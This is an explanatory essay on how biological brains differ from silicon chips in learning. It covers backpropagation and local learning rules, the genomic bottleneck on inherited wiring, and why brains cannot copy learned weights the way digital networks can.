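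### A chip factory and an embryo

Gerzhik and colleagues made small chips to hold their bacteria, using a simpler process than making a processor requires. They baked a silicon wafer at 1,050 °C for more than three hours to grow a layer of glass on it. They covered it with a light-sensitive film, shone light through a patterned mask, and used an electron beam to evaporate titanium and gold onto the surface. After dissolving the film, they added insulating layers, etched openings with reactive gas and cut the wafer into squares.

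A processor goes through hundreds of such steps over two or three months. It starts as silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the pattern with light, work in a vacuum because air absorbs the light they use. A Dutch company assembles these machines using mirrors from Germany, and many of the chips they print are made in Taiwan.

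An embryo builds with warm salt water, oxygen and whatever its mother has eaten or stored in the egg. It can't purify one element and keep everything else out, because its cells would die. It also can't pause halfway, whereas a half-finished silicon wafer can sit in a sealed box for days.

All that equipment lets the factory make identical copies. The same masks print the same circuit on every wafer, so a program that runs on one chip will run on the next. Some chips come out faulty, so the manufacturer tests them all and discards the bad ones or turns off their faulty sections. Metal wires and transistors also make the chip fast, and mains electricity lets it use far more power than any animal could spare.

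The chip can also release that power in a tiny space. A V100 uses up to 300 watts, and its main piece of silicon has a volume of about 0.6 cubic centimetres. If most of the heat comes from there, the silicon produces roughly 30,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as the brain does. Brain tissue heated at that rate would boil in about half a second. Chips withstand this heating because silicon and copper still work at 80 °C and an engineer can attach a metal heat sink and a fan.

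## Do those limits also restrict how the brain adjusts its connections?

Copper wires and a heat sink let a chip compute faster, but how much a network learns from an experience depends on how its weights change afterwards. In a human brain, the weights are the strengths of roughly 100 trillion synapses. When a child throws a ball and misses, some of those synapses contributed to the miss and most did not. Researchers call the task of telling them apart the credit assignment problem.

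A learner could improve by changing one weight at a time and keeping the changes that help. At one trial a second, testing every synapse in a brain once would take about three million years. Changing many weights at random together is faster, but makes the effect of each change hard to separate from the others. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) explain in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that this is why learning slows badly in large networks if every neuron receives the same single error signal.

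Backpropagation, the standard learning rule of artificial networks, works out the effect of every weight on the network's error in one backward sweep. The sweep takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards.

### Backpropagation with numbers

Take a network with an input x, a hidden layer of neurons h and an output y. V is the table of weights from the input to the hidden layer, and W is the table from the hidden layer to the output. If each neuron simply adds up its weighted inputs, then

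h = Vx and y = Wh

The error e is the target minus the output. Backpropagation changes the weights as follows, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step:

ΔW = η e hᵀ

δ = Wᵀe

ΔV = η δ xᵀ

The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places, so Wᵀ contains the same weights as W but runs from the output back to the hidden layer. The middle line gives each hidden neuron its share of the blame, δ. (In most networks the neurons respond nonlinearly, which multiplies each δ by the slope of the neuron's response. Deeper networks repeat the middle line once for every extra layer.)

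Suppose there is one input, set to 1, and two hidden neurons, A and B. The target is 1 and the step size is 0.1.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second-layer weight | 2 | −1 |
| Share of blame (error × second-layer weight) | 1 | −0.5 |
| New first-layer weight | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| New second-layer weight | 2.025 | −0.975 |

The output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the error is 0.5. After the changes, the output is 2.025 × 0.6 − 0.975 × 0.45 = 0.78, so the error falls by more than half.

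Neuron B's first-layer weight had to fall because B's connection to the output is negative, so more activity in B would lower the output. If both neurons had received the plain error of 0.5, both first-layer weights would have risen to 0.55 and the output would have reached only 0.58. Computing the right error for each hidden neuron therefore requires the weight of that neuron's connection to the output.

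### Why cells cannot do this exactly

That strength belongs to a synapse on another cell, at the far end of the neuron's axon. Impulses normally travel down the axon and cross the synapse in one direction. Cells do move molecules back up their axons, but Lillicrap and colleagues note that this transport is orders of magnitude slower than the impulses and far too slow for backpropagation.

A second set of axons could carry errors backwards. For exact backpropagation, though, every backward synapse would have to match the strength of its forward counterpart, even as both changed. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Many brain areas have connections in both directions, but nobody has found such precise matching.

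The information available at a synapse is also limited. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that changes in cortical synapses seem to depend only on the activity of the two neurons they join, possibly along with a chemical signal that reaches many cells at once. A rule that uses only this information is called local. In backpropagation, by contrast, each change depends on everything between that synapse and the output. Backpropagation also has separate forward and backward phases, and the network must store its forward activity until the errors arrive.

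### One weight used in many places

Artificial networks can also use weight sharing, in which many parts of the network use the same weight. An image network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner of a picture can then detect it anywhere.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, compared networks that share weights between places in an image with networks that don't. In one of their designs, the first layer applies 64 detectors at 256 places, each detector covering a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in three colours. The layer needs 4,800 weights with sharing (64 × 5 × 5 × 3) and 1,228,800 without it. Without sharing, each copy of a detector also learns only from what appears at its own place.

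A computer can use the same stored number at all 256 places. Synapses are separate structures, each with its own history, and no known process keeps distant ones exactly equal. They could still become similar, because as the eye moves, much the same edges fall on every part of the retina over time.

Bartunov and colleagues used backpropagation to train networks with and without sharing. Sharing made only a modest difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the network with sharing was wrong 63.9 per cent of the time, and the one without it 71.4 per cent. Both networks were poor by later standards, so the gap may be a different size in better ones.

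Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) lists weight sharing among the things a brain cannot do, and notes that it is essential to transformers, the networks behind most language models. This overstates the brain's disadvantage with language. A transformer applies the same weights to every word in a passage, but a person who hears the words one after another also reuses the same synapses for each one. The brain still cannot share weights between different places, and it lacks the speed that comes from processing many words at once.

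### Learning with random backward weights

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones. Their rule, feedback alignment, replaces Wᵀ with fixed random numbers. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, its final error was 2.1 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for backpropagation.

The small network above shows how this can work even when both backward weights are an unlucky −1. Each hidden neuron then receives an error signal of −0.5, both first-layer weights fall to 0.45, and the output drops from 0.5 to 0.47, away from the target of 1. If the network keeps taking small steps, the output sinks to about −0.54 before rising to the target.

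The output recovers because the second-layer weights change too. As the first-layer weights fall below zero, the hidden activities become negative, and the ordinary rule for the second layer then lowers its weights to about 1.14 and −1.86. Their sum, which was positive, is now negative like the backward weights, so the signals that were misleading at first become useful. Lillicrap and colleagues show that learning needs only a teaching signal that points within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send.

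On ImageNet, a harder task, Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment misclassified 93.1 per cent of images, compared with 71.4 per cent for backpropagation in the same kind of network. Target propagation, which sends back desired activities instead of errors, misclassified at least 98.3 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing. The team cautioned that more tuning might help and that it was too early to dismiss these methods.

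Rules with better backward weights soon closed most of the gap. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested backward weights with the same signs as the forward ones but different sizes. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of learning rules by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), reports that this method came within a few per cent of backpropagation on ImageNet. A 2019 method called Weight Mirror did better, with an error of 23.4 per cent in a 50-layer network, compared with 22.9 per cent for backpropagation.

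Weight Mirror learns its backward weights from local signals. Between periods of training, neurons fire at random, and a backward weight grows when the two neurons it joins are active together. Because the activity passes through the forward weight, a stronger forward weight makes the two neurons' activity more closely correlated, so the backward weight gradually becomes similar to the forward one. Brains may not do this, but the method shows that a network can overcome the weight transport problem without sending weights back along an axon.

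### Rules that send no errors back

Weight Mirror and feedback alignment still send errors from the output back to earlier layers. Al Mubasher and Awad distinguish them from strictly local rules, which do not. As of August 2026, they knew of no strictly local rule that had matched backpropagation on full-size ImageNet or in a language model comparable to the GPT series.

One well-known local rule is Forward-Forward, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones, such as a picture with the wrong label. A 2025 version classified 26.2 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.2 per cent for a standard network trained by backpropagation.

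*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives two reasons why Forward-Forward does worse as networks get deeper. All the layers change at once, so each learns from inputs that keep shifting. The deeper layers also come to respond more and more similarly to different inputs, which leaves less and less to learn from. The proofs rest on restrictive conditions, and for the shifting inputs they give only an upper limit on the harm. In an experiment, however, learning did level off as the theory suggests.

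Wider layers may compensate for the lack of error signals. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained image networks one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next. Making a four-layer network 32 times as wide improved its accuracy by 14.8 percentage points with this method and by 8.0 with ordinary backpropagation. In one run at the greatest width, the layer-by-layer network peaked at 78.3 per cent, while the backpropagation network peaked at 77.4 per cent and then fell to 75.4. The researchers chose the training settings to suit backpropagation, which makes the result more convincing.

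A drawback of the method is that making every layer 32 times as wide gives roughly 1,000 times as many weights. In eight-layer networks, backpropagation's best accuracy was still higher than the method's. The tests used only CIFAR-10, and each layer learned with the help of a small temporary network that itself used backpropagation. Even so, the result is encouraging as a guide to how brains might learn, since they have many synapses and, as Mansur and Zylberberg point out, are wider and shallower than most modern artificial networks.

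Language models can also learn without passing errors through the whole network. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut 24-layer models into two or four blocks and passed no errors between them. Each block learned on its own to predict the next word, using a read-only copy of the final block's output weights. The copy came from the previous training step, so no block had to wait for the others.

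The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain likely at each step. For models with 2 billion weights, it was 20.9 with ordinary backpropagation, 21.6 with two blocks and 22.2 with four. The relative gap from backpropagation was smaller in larger models. With four blocks, it fell from 11.2 per cent at 340 million weights to 6.1 per cent at 2 billion.

The method still uses backpropagation within each block, through six or twelve layers, so it is much weaker evidence about synapses than it might seem. Yin and colleagues did not try smaller blocks because using eight would have taken much more computing power, given the extra parts each block needs. A brain might also divide its learning among regions, but its cells would still need a way to determine what contributed to an error within each region.

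### Error signals in living neurons

Recordings from mice suggest that brains send different error signals to different neurons. Such signals are hard to look for in ordinary behaviour because nobody knows how each neuron should change. Francioni, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025) by using a task in which particular neurons determined the result.

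Researchers connected two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse received a reward when the pattern reached the target. All six mice improved over two weeks.

The team compared activity near each neuron's cell body with activity in its upper dendrites, the branches that receive much of the feedback from other areas. As the error shrank, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than expected from the activity in their cell bodies, and the dendrites of the unhelpful neurons were less active. The pattern reversed when the error grew. A single signal sent to all the neurons could not have had opposite effects on the two groups.

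The researchers then used light to switch on other cells that inhibit these dendrites, and the error signals disappeared and learning suffered. But the inhibition also made the neurons less active generally, which could have disturbed learning in another way. The signals also differ somewhat from those of backpropagation, because they followed how fast the error was changing rather than its size. They may guide what the mouse does at that moment without changing any synapses. The McGovern Institute at MIT, where the team works, announced the study's publication in *Nature* in February 2026.

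Other studies have found error signals elsewhere in the cortex. *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* (2025) describes cells that respond to the difference between expected and actual reward. Some respond to the latest error and others to a total built up over several. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026) reports distinctive activity in upper dendrites when mice correct a badly aimed lick.

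In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) show how cells like these could carry out something close to backpropagation. In their simulated cortex, one population of neurons represents what the brain perceives and another represents errors. Each population has its own one-way connections between areas, and the two sets run in opposite directions. Synapses change according to local signals, and the network learns continuously, with no separate backward phase. The network follows backpropagation more closely when the error neurons have less influence on the other neurons' activity. Real cortex may work differently, but the model uses parts that cells can grow.

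### A rule that may be better than backpropagation

Most of these tests treat backpropagation as the standard a brain should try to reach. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain uses a different rule, prospective configuration, which suits an animal's circumstances better. Under this rule, neurons settle into activity that fits what happened before the weights change to make that activity more likely next time.

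In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, because it has injured an ear. It needs to stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

Suppose the sight of the river activates one hidden neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and every weight is 1. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound, but it also lowers the weight from the river to the hidden neuron, which the smell prediction depends on. With a step of 0.2, both weights fall to 0.8. The expected sound becomes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the expected smell drops to 0.8, although the bear had predicted the smell correctly.

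With prospective configuration, the hidden neuron's activity first settles at the level that best fits everything around it. The river and the smell both pull it towards 1 and the silence pulls it towards 0, so it settles at two-thirds. At that level it predicts too little smell, so the weight to the smell now rises. With a step of 0.5, the expected sound becomes 0.65, almost the same as before, but the expected smell falls only to 0.93.

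Song and colleagues found similar benefits in larger simulations. Their rule learned faster than backpropagation when the network had to update after every example, as animals generally must. It also forgot less when training alternated between two tasks, adapted better when the meanings of the outputs changed, and learned better from few examples. In simulations of earlier experiments, it reproduced how people adjusted to unexpected pushes on a stick, but backpropagation did not.

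The advantage might not last at larger scales. Programmers usually average backpropagation's changes over many examples, which removes much of its disadvantage. Song and colleagues used predictive coding networks in their main tests, and Al Mubasher and Awad list no results for this type of network on full-size ImageNet or in a language model. The settling also takes many steps of computation on a digital chip, though neurons might settle simply by acting on one another.

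### Does hardware change only the cost?

A brain's learning rule could also run on a chip. The blog post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* argues that similar learning algorithms given similar data should produce similar abilities, whether they run on neurons or silicon. On this view, hardware determines the resources each step of learning takes, but not what a network can learn. The post assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm unlike those used in AI today, and that people will eventually understand it.

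That is nearly true of a network that keeps its learning rule when it moves to faster chips, as in the earlier example. A chip could run the brain's learning rule without imitating the brain's cells. In the post's example, a ring of 30 neurons produces a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace the ring with one line of code for a wave.

But a learning method can be too slow to finish within an animal's lifetime. Testing 100 trillion synapses one by one would work, but it would take three million years. Forethought estimates that a person takes in about a billion "data points" by the age of 30, counting one per second, or one for every 100,000 or so synapses. A common guideline for language models recommends more data than weights, about 20 word pieces for each weight. The comparison is loose, since a second of sight and sound contains far more information than a word piece, but it shows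 how a short life and slow signals can restrict what a brain learns, even with an excellent learning rule.

How efficiently hardware runs a learning rule also affects which rules researchers develop. Al Mubasher and Awad note that today's chips are best at large batches of regular arithmetic, which suits backpropagation, and much worse at scattered local updates. Backpropagation's lead in the tests therefore reflects both the rule's merits and decades of work on chips and software that suit it. The claim that hardware affects only efficiency holds when the rule is fixed and there is enough time, but neither brains nor engineers meet both conditions.

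### How much language a child needs

People learn language from far fewer examples than machines do, which would be surprising if local learning were a severe handicap. American children hear an average of about 12,000 words a day from adults, or about 44 million by the age of ten, although families differ widely.

The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion word pieces, or roughly 27 trillion words. That is about 600,000 times as many as the child has heard. The companies with the most capable models generally do not publish how much text they train on.

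The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the model also learns law, medicine, programming and over a hundred languages. A fairer comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to learn one language well. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, lets entrants train on at most 100 million words. In its first year, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words, on tests mostly of grammar and simple understanding.

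Those entries went through their text hundreds of times, which no child does with everything it hears. The organisers later limited the number of passes to ten. In the 2024 contest, they found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so more computation can partly make up for a lack of text. Researchers at Stanford University reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained on 200 million word pieces, using larger networks, repeated passes and averaging over several models, and got results that would have taken about five times as much text with the usual method.

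Developers of large models have mostly had plenty of text and wanted to save computation, so they have had little reason to make the models learn as much as possible from each sentence. Part of the child's apparent advantage therefore comes from that choice. A factor of five is far smaller than 600,000, but the larger ratio also covers all the other subjects the model learns.

The child's remaining advantage could come from the structure of a newborn's brain rather than from a better learning rule. Evolution shaped that structure, within the limits of what genes can specify. A language model usually starts from random weights, although its designers chose its layout after years of experiments.

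A child also has other senses. If each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 140 trillion bytes through both eyes. At four bytes per word piece, that is about as much as Qwen3's training text. Much of this visual data is repetitive, and the two eyes see nearly the same scene. Blind children also learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot be essential for learning language. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models.

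Children also choose much of what they learn from, whereas a model in its main phase of training is trained on whatever text comes next. When a toddler points at a dog and someone names it, the toddler hears the word when it is most useful. Adults also adjust their speech to what a child can follow.

Nobody has separated these influences well enough to say how good the brain's learning rule is. But children become fluent without huge amounts of language, so a learner made of cells doesn't necessarily need them.

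### Building constraints and good design

Tissue very probably cannot run exact backpropagation or keep distant synapses exactly equal. As with a steel claw, this matters only to the extent that cells have no other way to get the same effect. Backward weights often need to match the forward weights only roughly, and Weight Mirror shows that local signals can produce a close match. But because distant synapses can't share weights, the brain has to learn the same thing separately in many places, which takes more experience. This need for repeated learning is the clearest case in which being built of cells restricts learning as well as hardware.

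Local learning may be a good design even for engineers who could build something else. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) notes that local rules move less information between layers, allow layers to update in parallel and may save energy on suitable hardware. Cutting Yin and colleagues' 2-billion-weight model into four blocks reduced the peak memory on each chip from 48 to 27 gigabytes. Avoiding long-distance communication matters even more in a brain, because its signals are slow and its energy is scarce.

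Animals learn from each event as it happens more because of how they live than because of how they are built. An animal that has just eaten something poisonous can't wait for a batch of similar meals before it changes its behaviour. A robot in the same position would also need a learning rule that works after one example, whatever its hardware.

Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that the brain's wide, shallow shape may allow local rules to work well, which could explain why it has that shape. Slow signals could also explain it. People can recognise what is in a picture in about 150 milliseconds, and if each neuron takes around 10 milliseconds to respond, there is time for only about 15 steps in a row. A brain with hundreds of layers would recognise a predator too late, even if its cells could run backpropagation perfectly.

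## Why can a brain not inherit or copy what another has learned?

The synaptic changes a brain makes as it learns are lost when its owner dies. The child of two chess champions still has to learn how a knight moves. An artificial network stores its weights as a list of numbers, and anyone who has the list can run the same network on another computer. Brains have no way to copy their synaptic strengths like this, either from parent to child or between adults.

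### A genome is too small to list the connections

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes 2 bits to record, so the genome contains 6.2 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. (People have two copies, but these are nearly identical.) Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of it. The functional part may therefore be some 620 million bits, which include the instructions for building the liver and skin as well as the brain.

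The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how much information a full list of the brain's wiring would need. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹), so naming the targets of 100 trillion synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Measurements of synapse sizes in rats suggest that recording each synapse's strength would add 4 or 5 bits, for a total of about 4.2 × 10¹⁵. That is nearly 700,000 times the number of bits in the whole genome and about 7 million times the number in its functional part.

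The genome is far too small even under more generous assumptions. Most connections are local, and if each neuron could connect only to 100,000 neighbours, 17 bits would be enough to specify each target. The full list of connections would still be about 350,000 times too long for the genome. *Lost in translation* uses an estimate of one bit per synapse, which it describes as implausibly low, and even that total is 16,000 times more than the genome holds.

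For a tiny brain, the genome is large enough to specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which connect to which needs only about 90,000 bits (302²), while its genome holds about 200 million.

Cells cannot build a large brain from a list of its connections. A full list for a human brain would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ base pairs. The DNA in each cell would be some 700 kilometres long when stretched out and would weigh roughly a thousand times as much as an ordinary cell. At the present human mutation rate, each child would also have about 25 million new errors in the list. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, and he suggests that a small genome may therefore be an advantage. But a genome of that size would still be far too small for the list, and most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences.

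A child could not inherit what its parents had learned even if DNA could store unlimited information. Learning changes synapses, and no known process records their strengths in an egg or sperm.

Worms may be a small exception. In 2019 Coleen Murphy's laboratory at Princeton reported that when *C. elegans* learned to avoid a harmful bacterium, its descendants avoided it too for four generations, apparently because of small RNA molecules. A second laboratory could not reproduce the effect beyond the first generation, but a third did. If the effect is real, the worms inherit about one bit of learning, which is whether to avoid that bacterium.

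### What the genome can specify

A short rule can produce the same huge structure every time. Zador's example is "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which wires up a grid of any size. The genome's size therefore only rules out wiring that has no short description. *Lost in translation* concludes from its numbers that much of the brain's working structure must differ from person to person, but the numbers by themselves do not show this. Brains do differ, because chance and experience affect how they grow.

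Genes specify cell types, the molecules on cells' surfaces and the signals that guide axons. *Constructive connectomics* describes how cell division can leave related cells near each other with similar genes switched on, which creates gradients that a growing axon can follow. Listing every connection in a mouse's brain would take about 10 terabytes, but the paper argues that the genome needs less information than this, because growth could never produce most of the wirings that such a list could describe.

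Genes also specify learning rules and instincts. *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites newly hatched turtles heading for the sea as an example of behaviour that development builds in. Zador describes two species of deer mouse that dig different burrows. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

Many abilities combine instinct and learning. When a rat pup first leaves the nest, cells in its hippocampus immediately begin to respond to particular places. The tendency to form a map is innate, but the pup has to learn the map itself.

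### Squeezing a network through a small genome

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much ability a small genome could carry, using two kinds of artificial network. A large network performs a task, and much smaller ones act as its genome. In the simplest experiment, each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on molecular tags. A small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it for every pair sets all the weights in the large network.

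The researchers wanted the large network to work well before it had learned anything, using as small a genome as possible. They expressed this as minimising

J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the error before learning, H is the size of the genome and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error by repeating three steps:

1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
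2. Train the small networks to reproduce the resulting weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with these approximations.

For handwritten digits, they did this 500 times. Each round loses whatever the small networks cannot express, so the large network gradually moves towards solutions that are easy to compress.

| Task | Compression | Before learning | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
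| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| *BeamRider*, a video game | about 3,500 times | close to trained level | – |
| Running with a simulated cheetah | 4.9 times | close to trained level | – |

An untrained network classifies about 10 per cent of the digits and pictures correctly. When the team shuffled the weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the small networks had captured more than the right mixture of strong and weak connections.

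The compression ratios are less impressive than they look, because the large networks had far more weights than they needed. The digit network has 636,010 parameters, but a classifier with no hidden layer gets about 92 per cent with 7,850. The genome that achieved 94 per cent has 1,973, which is still a good result, but closer to fourfold compression than 322-fold. In *BeamRider*, an untrained network scores about half as much as a trained one.

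All these ratios are far below the 700,000 a human brain would need. Larger networks might compress further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit to each label. But the labels only distinguish the neurons from one another. Nobody knows whether a few hundred million bits of rules could produce everything a newborn human can do if growth worked like this.

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biologically unrealistic in that the genome changes to match what the large network has learned, as if parents could pass on acquired skills. Natural selection can produce a similar result much more slowly, through what biologists call the Baldwin effect. If animals that quickly learn to fear foxes leave more young, their descendants may need less and less experience to develop the fear.

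Other researchers have varied the design. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version whose genome gives a range of likely values for each weight, which is closer to how chance affects growth. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applied the limit to learning rules. It gave each neuron a few numbers that together determine how its connections change, instead of giving every connection a separate rule. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks with feedback loops performed as well with compressed weights as with ordinary ones on two tasks, and were more robust to noise.

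### Does the bottleneck help a brain learn?

Zador argues that the genome's small size may be an advantage. A network with too many adjustable weights can memorise chance details of its training examples and then fail on new ones. A small genome has no room for such details, so it favours wiring rules that work in many situations. For example, the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring.

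Some of Shuvaev and colleagues' results support him. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained it to read house numbers. Starting from the trained weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed weights worked just as well. When they carried over only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version.

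The cheetah is a clearer example. With ordinary training, it often learned to move by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, but with compressed weights it ran normally. When the team then increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network adapted much faster, because the ordinary one first had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

Other results count against the idea. Compression gave the picture network a better start, but the network then learned no faster than an ordinary one that had reached the same accuracy. Compressed weights from the digit task slightly slowed learning about pictures of clothes. Transferring only the last two layers of the CIFAR-10 network also slowed learning about house numbers, probably because those layers were specific to the original pictures.

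*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that species with tighter genetic limits will depend more on learning after birth. This would be hard to test because mammals have genomes of broadly similar size. The species with the tightest limits are therefore mostly those with the largest brains, and they may learn more for other reasons.

The bottleneck loses particular knowledge, whatever its effect on general rules. The compressed digit network misclassifies three times as many digits as the trained one. An engineer can compress a network to get simple, general wiring and still keep the original, but a newborn animal has no uncompressed original.

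### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Even if a surgeon could measure every synapse in an expert's brain, the measurements would be of little use to a student, because the student's brain is wired differently.

Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal". *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his 2022 definition, in which the learned weights are useful only on one particular piece of hardware and the computation "dies with the hardware". He was thinking partly of future computers. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton explains that engineers could save a lot of power by using analog chips that each behave slightly differently, with a learning rule that adapts to each chip's quirks. To move the knowledge to a new chip, they would then have to train it to imitate the old chip's outputs, which he compares to education and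 calls "a slow and painful process".

Combining the weights of two networks that are wired differently can erase what both have learned. Suppose two networks with inputs p and q have each learned to output p − q. In one, hidden neuron A copies p, B copies q, and the output is A − B. In the other, A copies q, B copies p, and the output is B − A. If their weights are averaged, both hidden neurons become (p + q)/2 and both output weights become zero, so the combined network always outputs zero.

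Digital networks that start from different random weights have the same problem. Networks that start as exact copies avoid it, and digital hardware makes exact copying easy. Each copy can process different data and calculate how its weights should change, and then all the copies apply the average change. If 1,000 copies process batches of the same size, the average is the change that one copy would have calculated from all 1,000 batches together, so every copy learns from the data that the others processed. Each added copy helps less than the last, however, because the average of enough examples is already a good guide to the next step.

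Hinton argues that this sharing lets chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person, and he expects digital computers to be better than brains at acquiring knowledge. *Mortal Computation* (2023) instead argues that AI with general abilities may need hardware that it cannot be separated from. But such a system dies with its hardware, a drawback Hinton accepts only to save power.

### Speech and weight updates

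In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton says that people have only language for sharing what they learn, while computers can share a trillion weights. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* puts speech at about 39 bits a second in all 17 languages studied. Syllables carry between 5 and 8 bits, and people speak more slowly in languages whose syllables carry more. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) give a figure of about 13 bits a second for understanding English, which is lower because context makes much of what people say predictable.

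Hinton has estimated that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A person speaking at 39 bits a second would need about 800 years without a pause to convey that much. A fast data-centre link, at 400 billion bits a second, could carry it in 2.5 seconds.

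This comparison exaggerates how much new information the copies share. They had identical weights before the update, so the update cannot contain more new information than the data behind it. Ten million word pieces of English, at four characters each and one bit per character, contain about 40 million bits, and a person could read them aloud in about a month of non-stop speech. The update is much larger because it includes the result of the learning for every weight. A copy that receives it can therefore skip the learning, which a person listening to the month of speech would still have to do.

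A faster connection between brains might not help much. Zheng and Meister find that people type, play video games and memorise at around 10 bits a second, even when the speed of their mouths and fingers isn't the limit. One champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) argues that even if an implant records from far more neurons, the brain may not form its next useful thought any sooner. These rates count only information that affects a task, so they are not a limit on everything a brain absorbs from its senses. But they suggest that replacing speech with a cable would not let one person copy another's skills.

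### Is weight copying like the wheel?

Animals lack wheels partly because wheels would seldom help them, and arguably the same is true of weight copying. Instinct covers most of what a short-lived animal needs, and it is available at birth. A parent's exact weights might also suit its young badly. The weights that control an adult's legs are adjusted to the size of those legs, and the adult's knowledge of where to find food may be out of date. When gravity changed, the simulated cheetah did worse with exact copies of trained weights than with compressed ones.

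People learn from their culture much of what instinct cannot provide. An American child hears 44 million words from adults by the age of ten. At five letters a word and one bit a letter, those words contain about 220 million bits, or about a third as much information as the functional part of the genome. Writing lets people pool what they learn, so a student can master in a year the calculus that took mathematicians many generations to develop.

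Instinct can help to restore a lost culture. Zebra finches raised without a tutor sing abnormal songs. In an experiment published in 2009, young finches learned from these birds but changed the songs slightly, and each later generation learned from the one before. Within three or four generations, the songs were close to those of wild finches.

Culture passes on what others have learned, but slowly. Children spend a decade or more at school, and nobody can learn to ride a bicycle just by reading about it. During a severe drought in Tanzania in 1993, elephant groups that left their usual park lost fewer calves than a group that stayed, possibly because their older females remembered an earlier drought. If a young female could copy that memory, she would not have to live through a drought to acquire it.

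Weight copying would therefore be much more useful to long-lived animals than wheels would, but they have no way to do it. Cells would have to read the strength of each synapse, find the matching synapse in another brain and set it to the same value. Many synapses have no match in a brain that is wired differently. The ability would also be hard to evolve in small steps, because reading synapses brings no benefit without a way to set them. Social learning is easier to evolve because a young animal benefits even from just following its mother to food.

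The building constraint is strongest for animals that grow each new brain from a single cell. Some flatworms instead reproduce by splitting in two, and each half regrows what it lacks. In 2013 researchers at Tufts University let flatworms get used to feeding in a dish with a rough floor, then cut off their heads. After regrowing their heads and having one reminder session, the worms started feeding there sooner than worms that had never been in the dish. Some trace of the experience seems to have survived outside the brain, so a worm that splits might pass a little of what it has learned to both halves.

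## How much could AI gain by escaping these limits?

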